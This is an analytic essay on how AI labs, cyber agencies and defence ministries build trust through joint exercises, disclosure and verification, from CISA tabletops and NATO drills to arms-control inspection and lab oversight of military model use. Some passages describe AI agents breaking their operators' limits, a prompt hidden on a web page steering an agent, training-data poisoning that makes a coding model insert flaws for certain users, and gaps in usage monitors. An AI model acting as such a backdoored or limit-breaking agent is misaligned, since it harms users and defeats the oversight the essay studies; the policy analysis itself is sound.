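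No revised edition seems to have appeared since, and no public account shows a lab or an agency following the playbook in a real incident. It may still have been used, since companies rarely publish their dealings with a cyber agency. But the exercises' main practical benefit, knowing whom to contact, has probably eroded as staff have left CISA. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said that staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat information, and that the remaining employees seemed to have less freedom to work with industry than before. This is one anonymous person's view, though it fits the scale of the cuts.

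CISA has also lost its central place in the government's work on AI. It played a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate with AI companies and infrastructure operators, and *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen". The agency still takes part in Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) launched in July as a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. A company that practised with CISA in 2024 may therefore have to deal with different people in a real emergency, depending on whether it has found a software flaw or lost control of an agent.

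### An incident the 2024 exercise did not cover

The first exercise treated AI as the victim of an attack, but in the worst incidents of 2026, a lab's own agents were the attackers. On 16 October 2026, CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for such cases. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they cover near misses as well as "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant action without instructions and breaks through the limits its operator set.

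An attacker's instructions count as instructions under this definition. If the agent in the hospital exercise had entered the network because it read a command that a hacker had hidden on a web page, the event would not primarily be a control incident. The lab might not learn the cause for days. An exercise could test whether the lab's staff report the break-in immediately or delay the report while they debate how to classify it.

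The practices call for organisations to run drills, score incidents by severity and set up channels for outsiders to report problems. They also include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But a lab can hold a drill without inviting any officials, and such a drill doesn't test whether the notice would reach the right government office. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, a useful step towards a joint exercise but not a substitute for one.

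CISA's page still listed only the two exercises in September 2025, and public reports of later ones between labs and governments are hard to find. Some may have taken place in secret. These could have helped the participants, but would give a hospital or a foreign government no reason to feel safer.

### What the labs rehearse alone

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. Security professionals disagree about the worst cases. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning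 that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched" (*AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, Entrepreneur).

The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, and the companies hoped to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. OpenAI said its "preparedness exercises" cover a range of scenarios, which its teams do not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies in other industries also plan for bad publicity, and OpenAI's exercises may well cover both stopping an attack and explaining it afterwards.

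But this kind of rehearsal does little for a government's trust in the labs, and may reduce it. CISA's exercises tested how companies and officials would respond together. In the planning Curi describes, the companies treat politicians as people they will have to persuade. A senator who learns about this planning from a news report could reasonably conclude that the labs expect a disaster and have already prepared their case.

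Curi reports that proposals for a compulsory "kill switch" on advanced AI have support from both parties, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. In a joint exercise, legislators, engineers and hospital managers could work through an order to use such a switch and see which systems would stop, which would keep running and who would be hurt. They would learn more from that than from a briefing by a company that wants a particular law.

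### Locked Shields

Locked Shields is an annual hands-on exercise run by NATO's Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia. National teams defend the computer networks of an invented country against a team of attackers. The national teams also have to answer legal questions and deal with the press, so the exercise includes some of what a tabletop exercise would test. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in 2022, according to Shoker and colleagues, and later editions were larger.

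The exercise runs on networks that can actually be broken but are separate from anything the public uses. A team that claims it can spot intruders has to do so in front of its allies, so the exercise tests competence better than discussion does. It is a weaker test of intentions, because most participants are allies and partners who already expect to defend each other.

Shoker and colleagues suggest adding foundation models to Locked Shields to explore the weaknesses they create. A lab could, for example, supply one agent to attack the networks and another to help defend them. The exercise would show officials what the models can do under pressure and show the lab how a military team handles them. It would also reveal the model's abilities to dozens of governments at once, which not every lab or defence ministry would accept.

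### Eligible Receiver and the proposal for AI labs

A government can also learn about its defences by asking its own specialists to attack them. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, a classified exercise in 1997, a National Security Agency team simulated coordinated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure. The team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment, yet the defences were inadequate. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) credits the findings with leading directly to the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command. The exercise gave the Pentagon a warning, but real intrusions into its computers several months later, in February 1998, also pushed officials to act, so the exercise probably deserves only part of the credit.

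Banerjee and Aarne want the government to organise similar exercises at AI labs. They worry about sabotage and about hidden changes that make a model serve an attacker. For instance, a spy might slip examples into the training data that teach a coding model to insert security flaws whenever an American contractor uses it.

An attacker would usually have to break into the lab's systems and then alter the model. Few people are good at both, so Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting the work. Intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computers and development systems, while private security firms would be given some access and try to corrupt a model.

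| | Eligible Receiver 97 | Banerjee and Aarne's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test defences against attacks on military networks and infrastructure | Test whether an attacker could break into a lab and secretly alter a model |
| Attackers | A National Security Agency team | Intelligence agencies and private security firms |
| Limits on the attack | Public tools and ordinary equipment only | Separate test systems for attempts to corrupt a model |
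| Results | Classified | Classified, with anonymous lessons shared among the labs |
| Scale | One exercise | One or two volunteers at first, then two or three more in the second year |

The private firms would begin with every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some in each round. The round in which the lab's staff start to catch the attacks shows roughly how much protection a lab needs. Attacking a real training run could ruin a model worth millions of dollars, so the firms would attack copies. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this makes the exercise less realistic and are not sure a copy is realistic enough.

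Splitting the exercise also makes the overall danger harder to estimate. Suppose the intelligence team breaks in on 3 of 10 attempts, and the private firm, starting with full access, corrupts a model unnoticed on 2 of 10. Multiplying these rates gives a 6% chance that a whole attack succeeds. That figure is right only if breaking in gives intruders the same access the firm started with. If real intruders usually got less, 6% would be too high.

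Starting gradually should help build trust, which Banerjee and Aarne name as one purpose of the pilot. A lab can see whether the intelligence team keeps to the agreed limits before other labs join. But the use of separate test systems is a safeguard only for the attempts to corrupt a model. In the other half of the programme, intelligence officers would look for ways into the lab itself and might come across unreleased models or trade secrets. As with joint tests, the lab could not be sure that the officers had reported every weakness they found.

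Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that participation could become compulsory in the third year for developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. That would bring in labs with something to hide, but it would also make joining a weaker sign of good faith. It could discourage the first volunteers too, since they would be helping to design an obligation for themselves. The government would do better to announce at the start what would make participation compulsory, so that labs know before they join.

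### Do exercises build trust or only confidence?

People who have taken part in AI exercises speak well of them. CISA's announcement, issued the day after the first exercise, includes praise from executives at about ten companies, much of it about what they expected to gain. Cisco, which took part in both exercises, says the second made the playbook practical. This praise is some evidence of the exercises' value, but companies seldom criticise a government agency in its own press release. The public accounts include no measurements of trust or performance before and after the exercises.

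In the CyberScoop commentary *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) argue that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because plans and checklists do not reveal their blind spots. This is plausible, and the invented hospital shows how it could happen, but the commentary isn't evidence of what exercises achieve. The studies of joint military exercises don't provide that evidence for trust either, since none of them measured trust between the partners.

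A survey of how well prepared participants feel before and after an exercise would be the easiest study to run, but its results could be misleading. People tend to feel better about a problem after spending four hours on it, even if they have solved nothing. A good exercise might also make participants feel less prepared by revealing gaps they did not know about, while increasing their trust in partners who admitted such gaps. That exercise would look like a failure in a survey that asked only about readiness.

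A better study would test what people can do. Suppose eight labs agree to take part, and a lottery picks four of them for a joint exercise. Three months later, an official calls all eight in the middle of the night and records whether the right person responds within an hour. If the exercise had no effect, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four labs that took part would pass and the other four would fail. But if three of the four exercise labs pass and one of the other four does too, chance would produce a result at least that favourable about 24% of the time. With so few leading labs, researchers could detect only a very large effect from a single round of calls.

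That trial would measure readiness, but a test of trust has to involve some risk, since people can claim to trust a partner without ever relying on it. Researchers could count how many near misses each lab reports when no law requires it to, and see whether the number rises after a joint exercise. They would have to check that any rise wasn't due to the labs having more near misses.

### How an exercise can damage trust

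An organisation gives up little by behaving well in an invented crisis, so in Kydd's terms this is a weak signal of good intentions. Fixing the problems an exercise reveals is a stronger signal, because the organisation has to pay for repairs or give up some control. Suppose an exercise shows that only a lab's chief executive can stop its AI agents. If the lab gives two deputies the same power, its partners can check that it has done so. If nothing has changed a year later, the government agency involved will have reason to doubt the lab's other promises. The agency would have been less suspicious if it had never found the gap, because it could have assumed that the lab didn't know about it.

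Governments can fail in the same way. After CISA's exercises, companies knew whom to call, but staff cuts then undid part of that work. A former official at the Department of Homeland Security and Cyber Command had argued in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that the playbook would depend on trust. A company that sent people to both exercises, commented on the draft and then could not reach anyone at the agency would have good reason to skip the next exercise.

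Organisers can also rig an exercise to succeed by choosing a scenario that everyone can handle, giving the players the answers in advance or stopping before the argument about the police. The participants then leave with unjustified confidence, and a real incident reveals both their weaknesses and the fact that the exercise was rigged. To help guard against this, each side can write an inject (an event introduced during the exercise) that the other has not seen. Organisers can also publish how many gaps were found and how many were repaired, without describing them, and outsiders should be suspicious if an exercise found none.

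Misusing what people say in an exercise does the most direct harm. If an official quotes a lab's lawyer to a prosecutor, or a lab tells reporters that a minister panicked, the other side will send cautious people with prepared statements next time. Sending someone without authority has a similar effect, even when the harm is unintended. A junior official may promise that the government will protect a lab's records, and the lab may plan around that promise, only to discover during a real emergency that he had no power to make it.

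## How allies and rivals decide what to reveal about military capabilities

A defence ministry that shows another country how well its weapons work takes a much larger risk than an official who admits in an exercise that nobody answers her agency's phone at night. The other country might fight it one day, or tell someone who will. But if the ministry shows nothing, its rivals are left to assume the worst and its allies can't plan around its forces.

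### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and both sides could often reach the same result by negotiating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries so seldom do. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a country can let inspectors in to show that it is keeping to agreed limits.

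Inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to give inspectors a good enough chance of catching a cheat, without letting them learn so much that their own government would gain by breaking the deal and using the information.

In an invented example, a country gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if caught, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection, p, reaches one third. Inspections also give the inspecting country military information worth 15p. That country would lose 6 by breaking the deal to use the information, so it keeps the deal as long as p is no more than 0.4. Inspections therefore work if p is between one third and 0.4. If the sites held twice as many secrets, the upper limit would fall to 0.2, and no level of inspection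 would both deter cheating and keep the inspecting country in the deal.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspecting side would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. In this model, inspection removes the need to trust the inspected country, but that country still needs some assurance that its inspectors won't exploit what they see.

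The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors need more access to find a weapon that looks civilian, or one that is small and can be built quickly in many places. The trade-off also depends on what else inspectors might see near the sites they visit. A ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium requires visits to a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning existing stocks into bombs could require visits to many military bases. An open country with a free press has fewer secrets left for inspectors to expose than a closed one.

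Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could monitor without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq feared that the United States would use the most intrusive inspections to overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it obstructed them even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. The world was never reassured, which contributed to the 2003 war.

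These cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. A government that never wanted limits can also use espionage as an excuse to refuse inspectors. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak, which is plausible for some hawks but gives others too much credit.

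### A rule for a single disclosure

Most disclosures are much smaller than an arms treaty, and a simple rule applies to them. A country gains by disclosing something if the benefit, B, is greater than the probability of misuse, q, multiplied by the loss that misuse would cause, L. For example, if B is 2 and L is 10, the country gains by disclosing only if q is below 0.2.

Under this rule, a ministry can make disclosure safer in two ways. An agreement with real penalties for leaks lowers q, and removing the most sensitive details lowers L. If L falls from 10 to 3, disclosure is worthwhile even when q is 0.5. A ministry that doubts its partner can therefore share a less dangerous version of the information, provided it is still useful.

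Nobody can take a disclosure back, so q, the cumulative chance of misuse, grows with time. If the chance of misuse is 5% a year, q reaches about 19% after four years and 23% after five, which is past the break-even point. Information that goes out of date quickly is therefore safer to share, but it also reassures for a shorter time.

### Why AI makes the decision harder

An inspector who counts missiles will probably find much the same missiles six months later, but a military AI system may have new software by then. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyberweapons with a similar effect, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships. States also want to curb the military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian ones, a dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*.

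Performance also depends on the data a system encounters and the people who operate it. A hypothetical targeting system might recognise 95% of tanks in a desert and 60% in snow, and do worse in both if its operators accept every suggestion without checking. A ministry that discloses only the desert figure may mislead an ally that fights in the Arctic, even though the figure is accurate.

The figure for snow is more useful to both the ally and an enemy. A camouflage pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every drone that runs the same software, so one leaked weakness can affect a whole fleet. The enemy may also want to cause an accident rather than avoid detection. US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into harming civilians or friendly troops, so that the host country would expel American forces.

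### Six levels of disclosure

A ministry can choose how much to disclose. The levels in this table run roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Who approves a system | Directive 3000.09 names the officials |
| The approval rules | Directive 3000.09; the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy |
| Test methods | General requirements in Directive 3000.09; more detailed methods that the White House ordered in 2026 |
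| Known limits | A congressional watchdog's review of ten Pentagon projects |
| Measured performance | Seldom public for weapons; allies may share it privately |
| Access to the system | Exchange of AI models in an AUKUS trial |

The order is only approximate. Revealing a system's average success rate may be harmless, while revealing one limit, such as that it cannot see in fog, could lead to a lost battle.

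#### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense published its main rules for autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

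The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon stays within the area and time its commander intended, and that the armed forces have tested it against an enemy who adapts. The weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms takes it outside what the officials approved.

Lawfare explains that the directive only determines which weapons need extra review, although many people believe it bans some. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a manned base. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The rules do not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that hacks enemy networks would not need this review.

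A rival can learn from the published rules what American officials are supposed to do, but not whether they do it. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official would not comment on individual systems. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret. Lawmakers have drafted a requirement, catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory, that the Pentagon tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver, its rationale and its duration, though these notices would be more useful to Congress than to Beijing.

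President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public. Yearly revision makes sense for fast-changing software, but a rival that relies on the published rules will have to check each year whether they still apply.

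In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft faced an uncertain path, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. A government finds it harder to abandon a law than an internal directive, so the Senate's version would be better evidence of lasting restraint.

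#### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to put senior officials in charge of the most consequential military uses of AI, review new systems for legality, train operators, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these measures, but each state decides what is appropriate, and nobody inspects the results.

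More than 50 states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2024. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn formally. But in February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign a separate statement of principles that 35 of the 85 countries present supported. The Declaration can still give its members a common vocabulary and a reason to meet, but it is a weak signal because states give up almost nothing by endorsing it.

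#### Tests and known limits

In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to produce standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials would review them before publication "where appropriate". Allies could use such methods to compare their systems with American ones, even if nobody published the scores.

Governments rarely disclose their systems' limits, but auditors sometimes do. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know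 whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

The survey covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. But it is more believable than a ministry's praise of its own safeguards, because the auditors don't answer to the Pentagon. It also describes general problems without revealing to an enemy how to defeat a particular weapon. A country without independent auditors cannot reassure others in this way, so China's rulers would first have to create an independent audit office.

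### What allies share when they work together

Allies can reveal more than rivals can because misuse is less likely and the benefit is larger. If two armies plan to fight together, each needs to know when the other's system will mistake a friendly vehicle for a hostile one. A joint trial with real vehicles forces them to find this out in a way that a general promise of openness does not.

In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States held their first joint AI trial under AUKUS, their security partnership. More than 70 military staff, civilians and contractors took part at Upavon, in southern England. Drones from different countries worked as a single swarm to find and track military vehicles, including a British tank. The partners exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in flight.

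Exchanging models is close to the highest level of disclosure. An ally with a working copy can test the model on its own pictures and find weaknesses that the maker never mentioned. The public learned much less than the partners. The governments named the achievement and some of the equipment but did not publish how often the swarm was wrong.

A later trial in South Australia did more to test the equipment's limits. The three countries attacked robotic ground vehicles with electronic jamming and lasers, and interfered with their navigation, to see whether the vehicles could still complete their missions. Such a trial produces information an enemy would want. The partners can share it because they have vetted staff, long-standing agreements on handling secrets, and intelligence services that have worked together for decades.

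Even these allies, whose armed forces trusted each other, needed new law because American arms-export rules required licences for much of what they wanted to exchange. In September 2024 the State Department introduced an exemption for approved organisations in Australia and Britain. The exemption excludes a list of technologies, and Australian companies do not qualify for it automatically.

The AUKUS trials fit the 2023 workshop's claim about high-trust settings, though three close allies might have exchanged the same models without a trial. Working together probably at least made the allies more specific in what they told each other, because an engineer has to ask what input data another country's model needs before she can connect it to her drone, and a general statement about shared values would not include that detail.

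Close allies can also withhold information from each other. Gallego, a US senator, had to ask the Pentagon whether and how often it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons it was placing in their territory or moving through it. These weapons put the host country's civilians at risk, so the host would gain more than most countries from learning the weapons' limits, even if it never joined a trial.

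### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Sometimes a partner cannot disclose a secret even if it trusts the other side completely. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping other countries make them. In 2007 the two countries began to study how inspectors from a non-nuclear country could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how to build one.

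Britain and Norway tested their ideas for verifying the dismantling of nuclear weapons in a June 2009 exercise in Norway, in which they swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They dismantled a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The swap avoided any risk to British secrets and let each side experience the procedures from the other's position. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verification, observed the exercise.

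The inspectors had to track one object from room to room without examining it. They sealed containers and doors so that any tampering would show, and recorded each step. The hosts covered sensitive equipment and escorted the visitors. A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, focused on how a host could give inspectors enough access to a sensitive site while still controlling what they saw.

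The partners also designed an instrument called an information barrier. A detector inside a closed box measures the radiation from a container, and a computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria. The inspectors see only a green or red light, because the detailed measurement could reveal something about a warhead's design.

But both sides then have to trust the box. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green, and the host worries that it secretly records the data. Britain and Norway built it together from simple parts so that each could examine the design. Choosing boxes at random can also help. Suppose a host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one to use and take five of the others apart. If the host has rigged only one box, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it. Rigging more boxes lowers the host's chance of cheating undetected,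 because the inspectors are more likely to find a rigged box among the five they take apart. This assumes that they would recognise a rigged box when they opened it.

The exercises did not solve the whole problem. A radiation reading can confirm that a container holds the right kind of material, but a cheating country might put that material in a fake warhead and keep the real one. Britain and Norway were also friendly, and neither expected the other to use what it learned in a war. Sweden and the United States still found the work promising enough to join, and the four countries ran a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017.

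A ministry could try something similar with AI by running a test that both sides had agreed on, on a sealed computer, and revealing only whether its system passed. A test of whether the system always waits for a human before it fires would reveal little about how well it aims. But a pass would be less lasting evidence than a dismantled warhead, because the ministry could install different software the next day. The two sides would also have to limit the number of questions, because a rival that received separate answers for fog, snow and darkness would know which conditions favored an attack.

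### The Vienna Document and Zapad 2017

Rivals have more experience disclosing military exercises than disclosing software. The 2011 Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, normally requires a country planning a large exercise to tell the others at least 42 days ahead. If the exercise is larger still, the country must also invite them to send observers. Each requirement applies when an exercise reaches any one of its main size thresholds.

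| | Notify the others | Invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |

Lower thresholds apply to landings from the sea and parachute drops. Countries must exchange data on their forces every year and accept a few short-notice inspections. When visitors observe an exercise, the host explains its purpose and lets them watch the troops. A neighbour can then compare the announcement with what happens.

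A country can escape some of these duties without openly breaking the rules. If it calls an exercise without warning its own troops, it needs to notify other countries only when the exercise begins. President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops on 26 February 2014, as Russian forces were seizing Crimea. A country can also divide one large exercise into several that each stay below a threshold.

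The second method was at the centre of the dispute over Zapad 2017, which Russia and Belarus held that September. They announced about 12,700 troops, 300 below the level at which they would have had to invite observers from every participating country. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, expected more than 100,000. Western officials suspected that Russia was leaving simultaneous drills out of the total by counting them as separate exercises, while Russia maintained that they were separate. Later Western estimates were mostly lower than von der Leyen's but still far above the official number.

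Belarus invited observers from seven nearby countries, including Ukraine and Poland. This was more openness than the announced troop numbers required, but observers at selected events in Belarus could not count troops in Russia. Some neighbours had feared that Russia would leave an occupying force in Belarus. It did not, but the exercise still damaged confidence because the two sides could not agree on how many people had taken part.

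A number just under a threshold is suspicious, but an honest planner might also choose it to avoid the expense of hosting observers. An inspection with wide access could have shown which explanation was right, but the Vienna Document allowed only short visits to limited areas. Access good enough to settle the question would also have shown NATO a great deal about how Russia fights, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

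NATO members proposed lowering the Vienna Document's thresholds for reporting military exercises and tightening its rules on snap exercises, but Russia declined to negotiate the changes while it saw NATO as trying to contain it. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia to explain the forces on its border. Russia gave no satisfactory answer and invaded later that month. It has since stopped taking part in the yearly data exchange.

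The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists other treaties, on observation flights, conventional forces and intermediate-range missiles, as already abandoned before Russia suspended transparency under the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. Good design alone could not have protected a procedure from this breakdown. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. If so, better thresholds may not be achievable until political conditions improve.

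Some contact continued, and in September 2025 Belarus let American officers watch part of the Zapad 2025 military exercise. This was useful to both sides, but such visits give less assurance when the host country chooses the observers than when it has to admit them.

The old thresholds would also miss much of what matters about AI. An exercise with 200 operators controlling thousands of small drones has too few troops to require notice. Governments could instead set thresholds for the number of armed drones, but they would still have to decide how to count a software update that lets the same drones attack without an operator.

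### The case for ambiguity

Secrecy can prevent a war as well as cause one. Suppose a rival will attack only if it thinks it has more than a 60% chance of winning. It would have an 80% chance against a weak defence and a 20% chance against a strong one. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it puts its chance of winning at 50% and does not attack. A weak country that opened its bases to prove its peaceful intentions would lose this protection.

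Strong countries can undermine the arrangement by revealing their strength. If the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that the defence is weak, it expects to win 62% of the time and attacks. A strong country therefore has a reason to show its strength, and once strong countries do so, the rival takes silence as a sign of weakness. A country with a good defence may still stay quiet if a demonstration would help the rival learn how to beat it. That exception probably matters a lot for AI, where an effective demonstration can also reveal what the system looks for and what it ignores.

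Ambiguity about weapons works only if it makes rivals cautious rather than prompting them to attack. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure about Iraq's weapons. The uncertainty may have helped to deter Iran, but it also helped to persuade the United States to invade. The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake by keeping Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation, secret from the Americans, so the system could do little to deter them.

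The argument for ambiguity is also much stronger for a weapon's performance than for the rules governing its use. An enemy that doesn't know how well a drone recognises tanks may hesitate to send tanks. Not knowing which official approved the drone gives the enemy little reason to hesitate, and it may mistake a malfunction for an order from senior leaders.

The Pentagon has nevertheless become less open about some of its rules. In April 2026 it approved a new doctrine for choosing targets, which is unclassified but not public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage that envisages systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements may be compatible, since the passage describes future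 systems and the official was describing current practice. But the public can read only the 2018 edition, so foreign generals have to guess when the new approach will replace the current one.

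## What labs and defence ministries tell each other about military use

The company that built a model may know little more about how it is used in war than foreign generals do. Once the model runs on a classified network, the armed forces know what they asked it to do and often learn whether the answer was right, while the lab knows how it trained the model and where it performed poorly in tests.

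Suppose a navy uses a model to summarise intercepted radio messages, and some summaries turn "no ships left port" into "ships left port". The navy can't show the lab the messages, because they would reveal whom it listens to. The lab may already know that the model loses negatives in long documents, but nobody has told it that a navy relies on the model to summarise them. Even if the lab hears of the problem, it may not want to explain the cause for fear of helping a competitor.

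Anthropic was in a similar position, since it cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. It could not read the risk scores that a monitor gave to prompts in Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The monitor also could not intervene. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

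Outsiders may not know which model is in use. In May, WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reported that the contractor Palantir had already pulled Claude from the Pentagon's platforms. In October, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had used Claude until the previous week. They also said Claude was part of Maven, the intelligence platform Palantir runs (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries the report).

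### Ways to close the gap

| Means | What the lab can check | What the ministry can check |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing directly, but it can sue if it learns of a breach | What it may do, and when the lab may withdraw |
| Usage policy | Nothing directly | What the lab forbids at present |
| Cleared lab staff on site | Real use, as far as staff may look | Whether the lab's experts can explain a failure |
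| Technical limits | Whether the model refuses a forbidden task before delivery | Whether it refuses a task the ministry needs |
| Logs | Past use, if an agreed auditor may read them | What its own users asked, and the answers |
| Joint acceptance tests | How the model performs on realistic tasks | Whether a new version is reliable enough to use |
| Reports to legislators | The ministry's public account, if there is one | The lab's account, if lawmakers question both |

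Contract terms and usage policies work only if somebody notices a breach. By January 2026 the policy for Anthropic's military platforms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. Conscientious officers can still consult a written rule to see what they should avoid, and whistleblowers can use it to identify breaches to report.

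Lab staff with security clearances, such as those OpenAI says it will embed at the Pentagon, can see when a military use breaches the lab's terms, but they may commit a crime if they describe it to their own chief executive. The lab and the ministry could agree in advance on a short unclassified warning, such as "this use is outside our terms", that staff may send without giving details.

Technical limits are easier to check because a refusal is visible. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. But such limits are too crude to enforce many military rules. A model given a list of phone calls may be unable to determine whether the callers are Americans or whether a judge has approved the search.

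Logs can show what happened, but somebody has to read them. Suppose a ministry's users send a million prompts a year and 200 of them break the terms. An auditor who reads 5,000 prompts at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one breach, and needs to read about 15,000 for a 95% chance. Risk scores like those in Claude Gov could shorten the search. If half of the breaches were among the 5,000 prompts with the highest scores, an auditor who read those would find 100. This works only if the monitor's designers anticipated the kind of breach that occurred. The auditor would also need a security clearance, and might be able to tell the lab only whether the ministry had kept to the terms.

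The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude already tested each new version before approving it. They gave it prompts that mimicked real work and compared its answers with established baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise the tests. In a joint test, Anthropic's engineers could point to known weaknesses, and officials could invent unclassified tasks that resemble classified ones. This is probably the easiest way to help the navy in the example, because nobody has to reveal a real message.

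Legislators can question both sides, but they depend on what the ministry chooses to tell them. The law required Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to notify congressional committees when he excluded Anthropic from sensitive systems, but his letters did not describe any milder measures the department had considered. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. The bill could give Congress facts that don't come from the department alone.

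### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

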